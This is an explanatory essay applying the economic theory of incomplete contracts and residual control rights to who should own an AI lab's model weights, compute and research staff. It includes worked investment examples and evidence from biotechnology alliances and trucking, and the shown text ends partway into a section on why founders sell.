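# Residual control rights over an AI lab's weights, compute and staff

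## What are residual control rights?

A residual control right is the right to decide how an asset is used in situations that no contract or law covers. The term comes from the property rights theory of the firm, which the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed in the 1980s and for which Hart received a Nobel prize in 2016. In this theory, owning an asset means holding the residual control right over it. The standard examples are coal mines, factories and printing presses. The question of who holds these rights also arises for an AI lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, because it may depend on much that it does not own. It may rent computers from one firm, license its models to another and employ researchers who can resign, and its agreements with them do not cover every situation.

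### A contract or a purchase

Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, traces the theory to ten days in the summer of 1983, when he and Grossman met at the University of Chicago and asked why a firm would buy another if the two could simply sign a contract. Their first guess was authority, since an employer can tell an employee which task to do. But a buyer can have much the same power over a supplier under a requirements contract, which sets a schedule of prices, p(q), and lets the buyer choose the quantity, q. Hart recalls that the guess failed because they were still thinking about complete contracts, which provide for everything that can ever happen and were the only kind in the formal literature at the time.

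Lawyers had long known that real contracts are vague in places and omit important things. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not say what happens in every situation that may arise. When a situation arises that the contract does not cover, someone has to decide what to do, and Grossman and Hart proposed that the owner of the asset concerned should be the one who decides.

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides contractual rights into specific and residual rights. A specific right is one that a contract spells out, such as a licence until a given date. Residual rights are all the others, and a party that buys an asset acquires the residual rights over it. In the paper's simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. The publisher then learns that a second print run would be profitable, but the contract has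 no provision for one. The owner of the press decides whether to print more, so the publisher can offer money for the extra run but cannot insist on it.

The publisher could have bargained at the start for a second run, and Grossman and Hart concede that the same is true of any single right. But a firm's operations have many aspects, each of which might matter in a different contingency, and they argue that assigning rights over these one by one in advance costs far more than assigning general control. Coase (1937) also observed in *The Nature of the Firm*, the essay that opened the subject, that the longer a supply contract runs, the less a buyer can usefully specify what the supplier should do, because forecasting is difficult.

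An owner in this sense keeps only the rights that he has not given away and that no government has taken. A firm that has pledged a machine as collateral, for example, may need its lender's permission to sell it. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) narrowed the idea of ownership to one power, that of excluding other people. An owner decides, for example, who may work on a machine or see an insurance company's client list.

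### The power plant and the coal mine

Hart's main illustration is a power plant that locates next to a coal mine to burn its coal. The two owners sign a long-term contract covering quantity, quality and price. The plant needs pure coal, but the contract does not deal with every impurity that coal can contain. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn, and the mine's owner may be within her rights to supply it.

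The two sides can renegotiate, starting from the rights each already has. The mine's owner is in the stronger position. If the talks fail, she goes on delivering high-ash coal. The plant's fallback if the relationship ends without agreement is coal hauled at great expense from elsewhere. She can therefore charge a high price for switching to low-ash coal. Economists call it hold-up when one party exploits another's dependence to demand better terms after the other has invested.

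In the theory, the plant gets its low-ash coal if the switch is worth more to the plant than it costs the mine, because both sides can see the facts and both gain from a deal. Hold-up changes how they divide the money. The real damage happens years earlier, when the plant's owner decides where to build. He cannot foresee the dispute over ash, but he can foresee that the mine will have power over him in some dispute, so he may build at an equal distance from several mines and accept higher transport costs.

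People can expect hold-up and still leave its cause out of the contract. *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm* (Hart 1989), an article for lawyers, explains how. There may be a great many events, each unlikely, with similar consequences. Providing for each one would cost too much, but the parties may have a good idea of how much they stand to lose, on average, by not doing so.

Instead of writing a better contract, the plant's owner can buy the mine in advance. He can then order low-ash coal and replace a manager who refuses to dig it. With that threat gone, he can safely build next door.

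The purchase also weakens the former mine owner's incentive to innovate. Suppose she stays on as manager and thinks of a more efficient way to run the mine. As owner she could have put the idea into practice and kept the gain, but now she needs permission, and her new boss can use his veto to take part of the gain. Since she expects this, she has less reason to look for such ideas. Whether the purchase makes sense depends on whether this loss is smaller than the loss from underinvestment at the plant if the two stay separate. The mine's owner could instead buy the plant. In Grossman and Hart's original version, she would then deal with the ash by ordering changes to the boiler.

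The argument depends on investments being non-contractible, meaning that no contract can specify them well enough to enforce. A contract can oblige the plant to build beside the mine in return for an upfront payment, which solves that part of the problem. It is much harder to oblige the plant to install a boiler that burns this particular mine's coal efficiently, and harder still to oblige a manager to have good ideas. Grossman and Hart formally model how much each side invests under each pattern of ownership.

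### Control and income

The theory defines ownership as the right to make decisions about an asset, whereas in everyday speech an owner also collects what the asset earns. The two rights often go together, as Hart and Moore acknowledge, but a firm can get a share of another firm's profit by contract, and has to buy the other firm only if it wants control over the assets. *Endogenous Firm Ownership in General Equilibrium* (Gans, 2025), a recent restatement of the theory, calls the rights to decide residual control rights and the rights to the earnings residual income rights.

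Grossman and Hart illustrate the separation of income from control with shoemaking. In the eighteenth century, much of the trade moved from workers' homes into factories. A worker might earn the same piece rate in either place, but the factory owner controlled more of the production because he owned more of the machines. An investor's percentage stake in an AI lab is therefore a poor guide to the investor's power. A right to a fifth of the profits gives the investor no say over the lab's assets unless some document attaches votes or vetoes to it.

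Contracts can also move control from one party to another when a specified event occurs. Hart cites research by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg on venture capital deals. These deals often give the investor control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set level, and leave the founder more control as the firm does better. Such clauses are workable because the parties can define earnings in advance and a court can check them.

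The early models assume that owners run their own firms, a gap Hart admitted in 1989. In a large public company, shareholders hold the ultimate rights but delegate most decisions to a board and managers.

### Why people do not count as assets

Coase thought direction by a boss distinguished firms from markets. Prices determine where resources go in a market, but a worker in a firm moves from one department to another because someone orders him to. Firms exist because using the market has costs, such as those of discovering prices and negotiating a separate contract for each exchange. An employment contract replaces those separate contracts with one, in which the employee agrees to obey directions within certain limits.

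Control over assets gives an owner indirect control over people. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz objected in 1972 that an employer has no special power of command, because firing a disobedient employee is no different from a shopper "firing" a grocer by shopping elsewhere. Hart and Moore replied that an employer who dismisses someone keeps the machines and the client list and can put another person to work with them, whereas the grocer keeps the shop when a shopper leaves. An owner can thus dismiss people selectively, while an outside customer can only break with the entire firm, workers and assets together. Employees who need an asset to be productive will therefore try to stay on good terms with whoever controls it.

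This is why the theory identifies a firm with its non-human assets. The list in Hart's 1989 article includes machines, inventories, buildings, cash, client lists, patents, copyrights and the rights and obligations in existing contracts. It leaves out skills, which economists call inalienable because nobody can buy or sell them. Workers still own their skills after a merger. Hart and Moore ask "Authority over what?" to argue that without non-human assets, there would be nothing for a boss to have authority over.

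Oliver Williamson's work is closer to the theory than Coase's. In *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) holds that all complex contracts are incomplete because people have limited powers of reasoning. When two parties have invested in assets specific to their relationship, either may be tempted to stop cooperating in the face of high-stakes "outlier disturbances", and a single hierarchy then has the advantage over a market contract. Williamson studies how parties govern a relationship after they sign a contract, whereas he classes property rights theory with the approaches that try to get incentives right beforehand.

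Hart criticizes Williamson for never explaining why hold-up should diminish inside a firm. A supplier who becomes an employee is as self-interested as before. And if mergers reduce opportunism, it is unclear why the whole economy is not one firm. Grossman and Hart answer that a buyer cannot commit to interfering with his new subsidiary only when interference helps, because residual rights are by definition powers that nobody could specify in advance.

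Williamson's approach looks like the better guide to a large shock in one respect. Grossman, Hart and Moore assume in their models that renegotiation costs nothing and always ends in an efficient decision, while Williamson expects trouble in the renegotiation itself. Hart has since accepted that reducing such trouble is at least one reason firms exist.

### An AI lab's weights, compute and staff

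None of these works discusses AI labs, so applying their categories to a lab's assets requires inference. Three assets matter most. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Compute is the chips, data centres and power used to train and run models. Staff are the researchers, engineers and managers who know how to build the next model.

Residual control rights are easiest to apply to compute, because chips and data centres are physical assets. A lab that rents compute has only a specific right to use it, for the period and purposes set out in its contract. The data centre's owner keeps the residual right to decide on any use the contract doesn't cover.

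Weights can be owned too. Gans includes intellectual property among a firm's non-human assets, and the closest older example is the insurer's client list, which is also information that its owner can withhold from others. The fit is imperfect because anyone with access to the weights can copy them, and every copy in someone else's hands weakens the owner's power to exclude others, on which Hart and Moore's definition depends.

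A lab can own its weights and compute, but not its researchers' ability to do research. It can own the code they write and ask them to sign non-compete agreements, although Hart notes that control over people has limits that control over things does not. His remark about the mine manager also applies to researchers. Buying the mine achieves little if only the current manager can run it, because that manager can demand a huge raise for making the same switch to low-ash coal.

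An older dispute, over General Motors' 1926 purchase of its car-body supplier, Fisher Body, shows how control of physical assets affects control of staff. The economist Benjamin Klein argued that General Motors had bought an organisation, so the Fisher brothers could no longer demand better terms by threatening to tell everyone to report to a new address on Monday morning. Hart replied that this was true only because the workers needed the factory. If the firm had had no physical assets, the brothers could have led the workers away as easily after the sale as before. An AI lab's staff have similar power, which is greater the sooner they could find comparable weights and chips elsewhere.

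A takeoff is a period in which AI capability rises very fast, partly because AI does the research. Lab executives and their partners can imagine one, much as the plant's owner could imagine a future quarrel about coal, but they cannot easily list the decisions it would raise. The equivalent of ash might be whether a partner's licence covers a model that another model designed, or whether chips reserved for customers should go to research instead. A contract would need to answer a very large number of such questions in terms that a court could apply.

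Even if a contract names a future event, the parties may disagree about whether it has happened. OpenAI and Microsoft tied some of their rights to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It is easy to verify that earnings have fallen below a threshold, but the parties to an AI contract could disagree for months about whether a system meets a definition like that one. Rapid AI progress also worsens the forecasting problem that Coase described, because a contract of ordinary length has to cover far more change. Under the theory, the owner of an asset makes any decision about it that the contract doesn't cover. If one company owns the weights and another owns the chips, both must consent to a decision that requires both assets.

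## How does ownership change what each party invests and gains?

If a power plant's owner expects to lose some future dispute with a coal mine, the owner will build the plant further from the mine. Grossman and Hart modeled this reasoning with two firms, each run by a manager who keeps the full return on the firm's activities. Giving one manager control over more assets generally makes that manager invest more and the other invest less, so the best ownership arrangement depends on whose investment matters more.

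### The order of events

The managers first sign a contract that only assigns ownership of the assets and sets a payment from one manager to the other. Each manager then decides separately how much to invest. Later, a situation arises that the contract does not cover. Both managers can now see which few decisions matter, such as where in the mine to dig, and the owner of each asset has the right to make the decisions about it. Because an owner can give up that right for money, the two negotiate.

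If the talks failed, each manager would get a fallback. Grossman and Hart assume that the talks succeed and that the two split the gain from agreeing equally. Write T for what the managers produce together and F₁ and F₂ for their fallbacks. Manager 1 then receives

F₁ + ½(T − F₁ − F₂) = ½T + ½F₁ − ½F₂

Manager 1 pays the whole cost of his investment but keeps only half of what it adds to the joint output, T, which discourages him from investing. He gets something back if the investment also improves his fallback. The talks always succeed, so nobody has to rely on a fallback, but it still affects his decision as much as the joint output does. Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, describes a manager who considers both the joint outcome and how good a position he will bargain from.

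Ownership affects what each manager invests and gains by changing their fallback, which is what they would have if the relationship ended. An investment is usually worth more to a manager who would still have the assets then. But two people cannot both control the same asset, so giving it to one manager to strengthen their fallback weakens the other's. Moore credits the economist Bengt Holmström with comparing assets to bargaining chips, which are in limited supply.

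The model assumes that bargaining costs nothing and that both managers have the same information, including about each other's investments, although they could not prove what they know in court. Hart adds the assumption that each side has enough money to pay the other whatever a deal requires. Ownership therefore affects the total gain only through the investments made before bargaining.

Grossman and Hart also assume that the first contract cannot cover the investments, the later decisions or the managers' private benefits. If it could fully cover any one of the three, the managers could reach the best outcome under any pattern of ownership. Grossman and Hart admit that their assumption is very strong, since a buyer and a seller can surely at least agree on a quantity. Moore warns that a different bargaining rule can also radically change the predictions.

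### A lab and its compute partner

Suppose a lab invests i in research and a compute partner invests j in adapting its data centres to the lab's models. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Together they produce 10i + 8j. The lab's cost is i²/2 and the partner's is j²/2, so each further unit of investment costs more than the last.

The parties have to settle in the contract who owns the weights, and only the owner has a copy. If talks fail, the other side gets nothing, while the owner keeps half of what its own investment would have produced, perhaps by running the model with someone else's help.

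The best possible outcome maximizes 10i + 8j − i²/2 − j²/2. An extra unit of research adds 10 and costs i, so it is worth adding until i = 10. The same reasoning gives j = 8. Together, the two investments produce 164 at a cost of 82, for a net gain of 82.

If the lab owns the weights, its fallback is 5i and the partner's is zero. Agreement adds (10i + 8j) − 5i = 5i + 8j, and each side gets half of that.

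Lab: 5i + ½(5i + 8j) = 7.5i + 4j

Partner: ½(5i + 8j) = 2.5i + 4j

The lab therefore chooses i to maximize 7.5i − i²/2, which gives i = 7.5. The partner maximizes 4j − j²/2, which gives j = 4. Together they produce 107 at a cost of 36.125, leaving a surplus of 70.875.

If the partner owns the weights, its fallback is 4j and the lab's is zero. Agreement adds 10i + 4j.

Lab: ½(10i + 4j) = 5i + 2j

Partner: 4j + ½(10i + 4j) = 5i + 6j

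Now i = 5 and j = 6. They produce 98 at a cost of 30.5, leaving 67.5.

| Owner of the weights | Lab invests | Partner invests | Lab's net gain | Partner's net gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible outcome | 10 | 8 | depends on the split | depends on the split | 82 |
| Lab | 7.5 | 4 | 44.125 | 26.75 | 70.875 |
| Partner | 5 | 6 | 24.5 | 43 | 67.5 |

Whoever owns the weights invests three quarters of the ideal amount, and the other party invests half. The lab is the better owner here because its investment is more productive. If the coefficients 10 and 8 are swapped, so that the two parties produce 8i + 10j, partner ownership yields 70.875 and lab ownership yields 67.5.

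The partner would still rather own the weights, since it gains 43 if it owns them and 26.75 if the lab does. If the partner owns them at the start, selling them to the lab before anyone invests would cost the partner 16.25 and bring the lab 19.625, so both would gain at any price in between. The assumption about money matters because a lab that cannot raise 16.25 in advance cannot buy the weights, even though the sale would increase the total gain.

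Two recent papers apply the theory to companies that build on AI systems. *Going Headless?* (2026) considers firms that sell specialised AI products through an "orchestrator", which controls the user relationship and decides which outside tools users see. A firm has less reason to invest in the relationship if its returns depend on how the orchestrator ranks it in the future. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) proposes a remedy for developers who build for AI agent platforms. The remedy is portability, the right to take some of their work elsewhere, which improves their fallback without anyone having to list what the platform might do. Portability would also help in the example. If the lab owned the weights but the partner could take away a quarter of what its own investment produces, the partner would invest 5 instead of 4 and the total would rise from 70.875 to 74.375.

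Grossman and Hart apply their model to insurance, where the asset, the list of policyholders, is also information that one side must own. Some insurers own the list, so an agent who leaves cannot take the clients along. Others sell through independent agents, who own their lists. The model implies that agents should own the list where renewals depend heavily on their effort. Figures published in 1977 and 1984 fit this prediction. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 12 percent of life insurance premiums but about 65 percent of premiums for property and casualty insurance, where customers switch more readily. The economist Howard Marvel had argued that insurers tie agents to themselves to protect their spending on advertising, but Grossman and Hart reply that this does not explain the difference between the two kinds of insurance.

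When there are two assets, such as weights and a data centre, each side can also own one. Grossman and Hart find that separate ownership gives both sides moderate incentives to invest, which is best when both investments matter. Separate ownership comes close to the ideal if each side cares mainly about the decisions over its own asset. If one side is almost indifferent to all the decisions, the other should own both assets.

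### People nobody can replace

Hart and Moore extended the model to any number of people and assets, including employees who own nothing but decide how hard to work at learning a skill. To divide the gains among more than two people, they replace the equal split with the Shapley value, which gives each party a share equal to its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join the group.

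Their simpler introductory example has a chef, a skipper and a tycoon on a luxury yacht. Learning a cuisine would cost the chef 100 and be worth 240 to the tycoon, the only possible customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both the others. A three-way split would give him only 80, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is easy to replace, so the chef bargains with the tycoon alone, gets 120 and learns the cuisine.

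The chef would also invest if he owned the yacht. But suppose the skipper can make a similar investment, by studying the local islands to plan a better route. If the chef owned the yacht, the skipper would face a three-way split and would not invest. Both invest only if the tycoon owns it, and this holds even if he invests nothing himself. They must each reach agreement with him anyway, so making him the owner adds nobody to the bargaining. Hart and Moore's general result is that a person should own any asset to which he or she is indispensable, meaning that the asset does nothing for other people's investments without that person. "Should" here refers only to the combined gain of the people in the model.

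For an AI lab, the result favours giving the weights to a researcher if nobody else could use them. A lab with hundreds of researchers is unlikely to depend so heavily on one. Its researchers may be closer to what Hart and Moore call a key group, more than half of whom must take part for an asset to be productive. They find that such a group should control the asset by majority vote, as partners do. Votes would help a large staff of replaceable researchers much less. If one party makes a big investment and many workers make small ones, the big investor should have all the control, because no division of votes can noticeably strengthen the position of more than a small fraction of the workers.

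The compute partner could also be the indispensable party, if nobody else has enough chips to run the lab's model. The lab's fallback is then zero even if it owns the weights, because it cannot run them without the partner, and it invests 5 instead of 7.5. Lab ownership now yields 61.5, compared with 67.5 under partner ownership, although the lab's investment is still the more productive of the two.

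The closest published application to AI is *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), which studies firms that use AI and have a headquarters and two local managers. In one example, the managers run cafés and know their neighbourhoods' tastes. If a manager cannot transfer that knowledge, the manager should own the café, because headquarters can do nothing with the building on its own. Ownership strengthens the manager's incentive to learn and leaves headquarters' incentives unchanged. The same logic is a reason to give researchers ownership of the weights if their knowledge is essential and cannot be transferred. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to weaken this case by turning personal knowledge into something a headquarters can own.

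Holmström (1999) argues in *The Firm as a Subeconomy* that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. The same limit applies to the worked example, which treats the lab as one person. It does not explain why the company, rather than its founders or leading researchers, should own the weights.

### Assets that are useless apart

Hart and Moore next divide the yacht into a galley and a hull, each useless without the other. Each of the three people can now make an investment worth 240, and the chef and skipper no longer depend on the tycoon as a customer. If the chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull, each needs the other's consent, so each gets 120 from his own investment. The tycoon needs consent from both, so he gets 80 from his.

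If the chef owns the whole yacht, he keeps the full 240 from his own investment. The skipper still gets 120 from his, because he already needed the chef's agreement. The tycoon has one fewer person to bargain with and also gets 120. No one has less incentive to invest than before, so assets that are useless apart should have one owner, although the result does not determine who that should be.

Weights and the software that runs them are close to useless apart, like a yacht's galley and hull, but weights and a particular data centre depend on each other less. A model needs chips, but it may run on another company's, and the data centre's owner can use its own chips for other customers. The case for a single owner is strong if the model works only on one partner's hardware, or if nobody else has capacity to spare. Otherwise the lab can rent chips elsewhere. A takeoff could strengthen the case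 without any change in the contracts, by causing a general shortage of chips that leaves the lab with no other supplier.

Hart and Moore also show that unrelated assets should have separate owners, because an owner who contributes nothing still takes a share of the gains. On this theory, a lab that depends on one data centre has no reason to buy the cloud company's other sites.

A merger between two firms that compete to trade with a third will probably weaken the third firm's incentive to invest, because the two no longer have to compete for its business. A merger between two rival cloud companies would have the same effect on a lab that could have used either.

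### Mutual vetoes

The lab and the partner could own the weights jointly, with neither allowed to use them without the other's agreement. In the basic version of the example, both fallbacks are zero and each side receives 5i + 4j, which is half of the output. The lab invests 5, the partner invests 4, and the total is 61.5, lower than if either owned the weights alone.

Giving the weights to the lab alone would raise its investment from 5 to 7.5. The partner would still invest 4, because it already needed the lab's consent. This is Hart and Moore's general argument against giving more than one person a veto over an asset: a second veto weakens one party's fallback without strengthening the other's. By this argument, either the lab or the partner should be able to decide on new uses of the weights without the other's consent.

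The argument assumes that people invest in their own skills and take the benefit with them when they leave, as someone can with an idea about how to market a machine's output. Hart and Moore note that the argument may fail if the investment goes into the asset itself, as with a technical improvement to the machine. *Incomplete Contracts, Shared Ownership, and Investment Incentives* (Schmitz, 2017) works through this case, in which an owner can keep using what the other side put in.

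Weights belong at least partly in the first group. A researcher who resigns leaves with knowledge of how to train models, but the results of past training stay in the weights. The partner's work also ends up in the weights if it makes the training run more effective.

In the example, mutual vetoes become better than either form of sole ownership if an owner acting alone keeps half of what both investments would have produced, or 5i + 4j. If the lab is the owner, the partner invests only 2 because it knows that its work will strengthen the lab's bargaining position, and the total is 60.875. If the partner is the owner, the lab invests only 2.5 and the total is 51.875. Mutual vetoes still yield 61.5.

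But Schmitz finds that vetoes lose this advantage if the parties can divide ownership into shares. He defines a share as the fraction of the asset's value that a party would receive if talks failed, so it concerns income more than control. If the lab holds 70 percent and the partner 30 percent, the lab invests 6, the partner invests 3.2 and the total is 62.48. A lab and its partner could each keep a stake in what the weights earn without either needing the other's permission to use them.

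Schmitz's *Incomplete Contracts, Limited Liability, and the Optimality of Joint Ownership* finds that joint ownership can be best for research and development when one party is short of money. In another paper, Schmitz finds that when the parties invest in the asset itself, joint ownership can be best only if those investments would keep enough of their value outside the relationship.

In all these comparisons, more investment is better because everyone starts out investing too little. Grossman and Hart's model also allows for overinvestment. An owner who controls everything might do better by acting alone, at the other side's expense, than under an efficient agreement. If the lab could earn 12 per unit of research that way instead of 5, it would invest 11, more than the ideal 10. Hart and Moore accept that hold-up can be useful when people invest too much, and that it may then be right to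 split ownership of assets that would otherwise belong together.

The model leaves out anyone outside the bargaining. If faster AI development harmed outsiders, the ideal level of investment would be lower for society than for the lab and its partner. An arrangement that looks wasteful to the two companies, such as a mutual veto over the weights, could then be better for everyone else.

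## How well has the theory stood up to evidence and criticism?

Biotechnology is a closer comparison to an AI partnership than the insurance business that Grossman and Hart studied. A small firm with scientists but little money signs an agreement with a large company, which pays for the research and expects to sell the result. The two cannot describe the drug in their contract because nobody has invented it yet.

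### Who should own an invention?

Aghion and Tirole applied the theory to research in *The Management of Innovation* (1994). In their model, a research unit works for a customer, and each can invest to make an innovation more likely. The contract can specify who will own the innovation but not what it will be. If the research unit owns it, the customer has to bargain to use it, but if the customer owns it, it can use it without paying the researchers more. The researchers then have little reason to put in effort that no contract can enforce.

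In an illustrative version, each unit of effort by either side adds 8 to the expected value of the innovation, and x units of effort cost x²/2. If the research unit owns the innovation, each side expects half the value and puts in 4 units. The innovation is then worth 64, the effort costs 16 in total and each side gains 24. If the customer owns it, the research unit puts in nothing and the customer puts in 8 units. The innovation is still worth 64, but the effort costs 32, so the customer gains 32 and the research unit gains nothing.

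The research unit should be the owner, since the total gain is then 48 instead of 32. But the customer would lose 8 by giving up ownership, and a research unit with no cash cannot pay that in advance. Promising the customer a bigger share of the eventual revenue does not help in this example, because the customer does best when it keeps all the revenue. The customer would give up ownership without payment only if the researchers' effort were so much more productive than its own that half the value of a better innovation exceeded the full value of a worse one.

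Aghion and Tirole also use the model to explain common terms in researchers' employment contracts, such as trailer clauses, which give an employer rights over what an employee invents soon after leaving.

*The Management of Innovation: Experimental Evidence* (2017) tested Aghion and Tirole's model in a laboratory experiment with 576 participants. As predicted, ownership affected both how much people invested and how they divided the revenue. However, communication between the two sides reduced the problem of customers refusing to give ownership to a research unit short of cash. Companies that negotiate for months can also communicate, so a shortage of cash may do less harm in practice than in the model.

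### Two hundred biotechnology alliances

In *The Control of Technology Alliances*, Lerner and Merges (1998) examined the terms of 200 alliances that biotechnology firms signed between 1980 and 1995, mostly with pharmaceutical companies. For each alliance, they counted how many of 25 control rights went to the company providing the money. The rights included managing clinical trials, manufacturing the product, controlling patent litigation and shelving a project.

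Research firms with more money kept more of the rights, as Aghion and Tirole's model implies, but the effect was small. In the regressions in Lerner and Merges's supplemental materials, an extra $100 million of shareholders' equity goes with about one fewer right for the financing company. Few firms in the sample had anywhere near that much equity. Repligen, with total assets of $41 million, was well above average. The regressions explain at most a tenth of the variation between alliances.

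Case studies show how a firm's cash position affected its bargaining with partners. In January 1978 the drug delivery firm ALZA had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it took in. The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy obtained eight of the eleven seats on ALZA's board, 80 percent of the votes, the right to license and manufacture any ALZA product, and a veto over ALZA's other alliances. ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, feared that a partner would drag out negotiations until ImmuLogic was nearly out of money, so it sold shares to the public in May 1991. It announced an alliance that December, on terms that gave it an equal role in planning US marketing.

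Repligen's 1992 agreement with Eli Lilly looks more like the efficient bargain the theory describes. Repligen had experience developing the main drug candidate and got a great deal of control over that work, while Lilly controlled the marketing. Both wanted to control manufacturing, and Repligen won. It would supply the drug at a price above its expected cost, and in return it accepted a royalty of 5 percent, lower than the two companies had first envisaged.

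Almost any account of bargaining predicts that a desperate firm will concede more, so the link between money and control is not strong evidence for this theory in particular. Aghion and Tirole make the more distinctive claim that control goes where it creates the most value unless a lack of cash prevents it. The evidence for this claim is poor. Early-stage research is the hardest to specify in a contract, so one would expect early projects to leave more control with the researchers, but they left less. Stronger patents were also associated with more control for the financing company when the research firm was poor, and with less when it was rich. Lerner and Merges conclude that the patent result raises doubts about whether companies design alliances to maximize joint value.

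Lerner and Tsai (2000) studied 200 biotechnology agreements in *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* Agreements that gave most of the control to the corporate partner when little outside equity was available were significantly less successful than the others. The parties were also more likely to renegotiate them if the markets recovered. Weaker projects may have had to accept such terms, which would explain part of the difference in success. Still, a lab that signs a compute deal when money or chips are scarce may have reason to expect a similar pattern.

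A contract can give a funder some of the control that ownership would. A company that funds research often worries that the scientists will spend its money on other projects. Lerner and Malmendier (2008), in *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, argue that when a contract cannot specify the research, the funder should have an option to terminate the agreement and, on doing so, take broad property rights. The threat of termination keeps the scientists on the project, and making termination costly keeps the funder from using it opportunistically. In 580 biotechnology agreements, such options were more common where the research was hard to specify in a contract.

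None of these studies directly observes who decided something that a contract left out. The 25 rights that Lerner and Merges counted are all specific rights. Those rights were not an all-or-nothing package, since only ten of the 300 possible pairs regularly appeared together. Grossman and Hart thought it too costly to assign rights one by one, but biotechnology companies assign many rights that way, and ownership settles only the rest.

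### Trucks and on-board computers

Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, could observe a change in what contracts can cover, which the biotechnology studies could not. A driver who owns a truck takes care of it, whereas an employee may wear out the engine by speeding to gain time for a longer break. But dispatchers often arrange the return trip only when the truck is close to its destination, and by industry convention an owner-driver can refuse it.

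In the late 1980s, trucking companies began to install on-board computers that recorded speed and engine use. Companies could then check and reward careful driving, which removed one advantage of letting drivers own their trucks. Baker and Hubbard therefore predicted that driver ownership would fall where the computers spread, especially on long hauls, where drivers have the most scope to speed and then rest. They tested this with US Census surveys covering 19,308 tractor-trailers in 1987, when almost none had the computers, and 35,204 in 1992.

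| Usual distance from base | Driver-owned, 1987 | Driver-owned, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 miles | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| 50 to 200 miles | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Over 200 miles | 21.1% | 13.9% |
| All trucks | 14.6% | 10.1% |

Driver ownership of trucks could have declined for many reasons, so researchers divided the industry into narrow segments, such as long-distance hauls of food in refrigerated vans based in California. Driver ownership fell most in the segments that adopted on-board computers most. Depending on the method, the computers account for a quarter to a half of the overall decline. The link was strongest for long hauls and for trailers that could easily pick up a return load, where an owner-driver's power to refuse matters most.

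A segment might have adopted the computers for some reason that also favoured company ownership. Comparing each segment with itself five years earlier removes differences that stay constant, but not those that change. Baker and Hubbard also tried predicting adoption from the type of cargo, since computers are more useful for dangerous goods whoever owns the truck, and found a somewhat larger effect. The main estimates, however, use only the 426 segments, out of 3,676, that had both kinds of driver in both years. A simpler calculation on all the segments found an effect too small to distinguish from zero, though many of these segments had no owner-drivers at the start, so their share could not fall. For short hauls the estimates had the opposite sign to the one predicted, which Baker and Hubbard attribute to grouping dissimilar trips together.

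Hart cites Baker and Hubbard's trucking study as support for the idea that ownership affects non-contractible investment. The study also supports Williamson, because Baker and Hubbard attribute much of the disadvantage of driver ownership to haggling after the truck has left, which Grossman, Hart and Moore assume away.

For an AI lab, the result suggests that better measurement can make ownership less important. If a cloud company could verify what a lab did with its chips, the two could specify more of that use in a contract. But a truck, unlike a set of weights, can't be copied and has only one location and one driver at a time, so the study provides little evidence about the ownership of weights.

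### Could a cleverer contract replace ownership?

Hart's point that people can expect hold-up without listing its causes also leads to an objection, which Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole make in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999). If the parties can foresee their possible payoffs and how likely each is, they can agree on a procedure for reporting those payoffs later, when they know what has happened and can describe it. If the procedure makes honest reporting in their interest, it could, under certain conditions, achieve as much as a complete contract, and ownership would then have no special role.

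Procedures of this kind go back to a 1988 design by John Moore and Rafael Repullo. Suppose a lab trains a model that turns out to be worth either 100 or 60 to its partner. Both companies can see which, but a court cannot. Their contract has the following steps:

1. The partner reports the value and pays that amount, unless the lab challenges a report of 60.
2. If the lab challenges, the partner pays a fine of 70 and may buy the model for 40.
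3. If the partner buys, the lab receives the fine as well as the price.
4. If the partner refuses, the lab pays a fine of 70 too, both fines go to an outsider, and the companies bargain over the model and split its value equally.

If the model is worth 100 to the partner, it would rather buy at 40 and keep 60 than bargain and keep 50. If the model is worth only 60, it would rather bargain and keep 30 than buy and keep 20. Buying therefore exposes a false report. The lying partner keeps 60 but pays a fine of 70, so it loses 10, whereas an honest report would have left it with zero. The lab has no reason to challenge an honest report, because it would lose 70 and get back only 30. So the partner tells the truth, and the lab earns the full value of its research whoever owns the weights.

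Philippe Aghion, Drew Fudenberg, Richard Holden and colleagues replied in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (2012) that such procedures are fragile. Suppose each company learns the model's value from a test that is very occasionally wrong. The partner's test shows 100, but the partner reports 60. A lab that expects honest reports will conclude that the partner's test came out low, whatever its own test showed. The lab then does not challenge the report, because the partner might refuse the offer of 40 and leave the lab with a fine of 70. Since the partner can lie without being challenged, honest reporting breaks down. Aghion and colleagues also proved that when only a procedure with several stages can secure an outcome, some pattern of errors, however small, allows a bad outcome to become an equilibrium.

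This reply shows that a large class of procedures fails, but it does not explain why contracts are incomplete. Grossman, Hart and Moore still assume that the parties can assign ownership and do little else, whereas real companies also use options, arbitration and rights to terminate. The objection is therefore still a reason to look for such devices before concluding that an owner will decide.

The elaborate procedures look unpromising for AI. Two companies testing a new model may often disagree. The fine in the example has to exceed 60 for a model worth at most 100, and few companies could pay a comparable share of a frontier model's value. Maskin and Tirole also require the parties to foresee their payoffs. A lab and its partner may find it no easier to put probabilities on what a takeoff would be worth to each of them than to list the decisions it would raise.

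### Why founders sell

The ownership of large technology companies also challenges the theory. Hart and Moore concluded that indispensable people should own the assets they work with, yet outside investors own most of these companies, including many that their founders still run. Gans offers an explanation that keeps the theory's account of bargaining but adds a market in which owners can sell.

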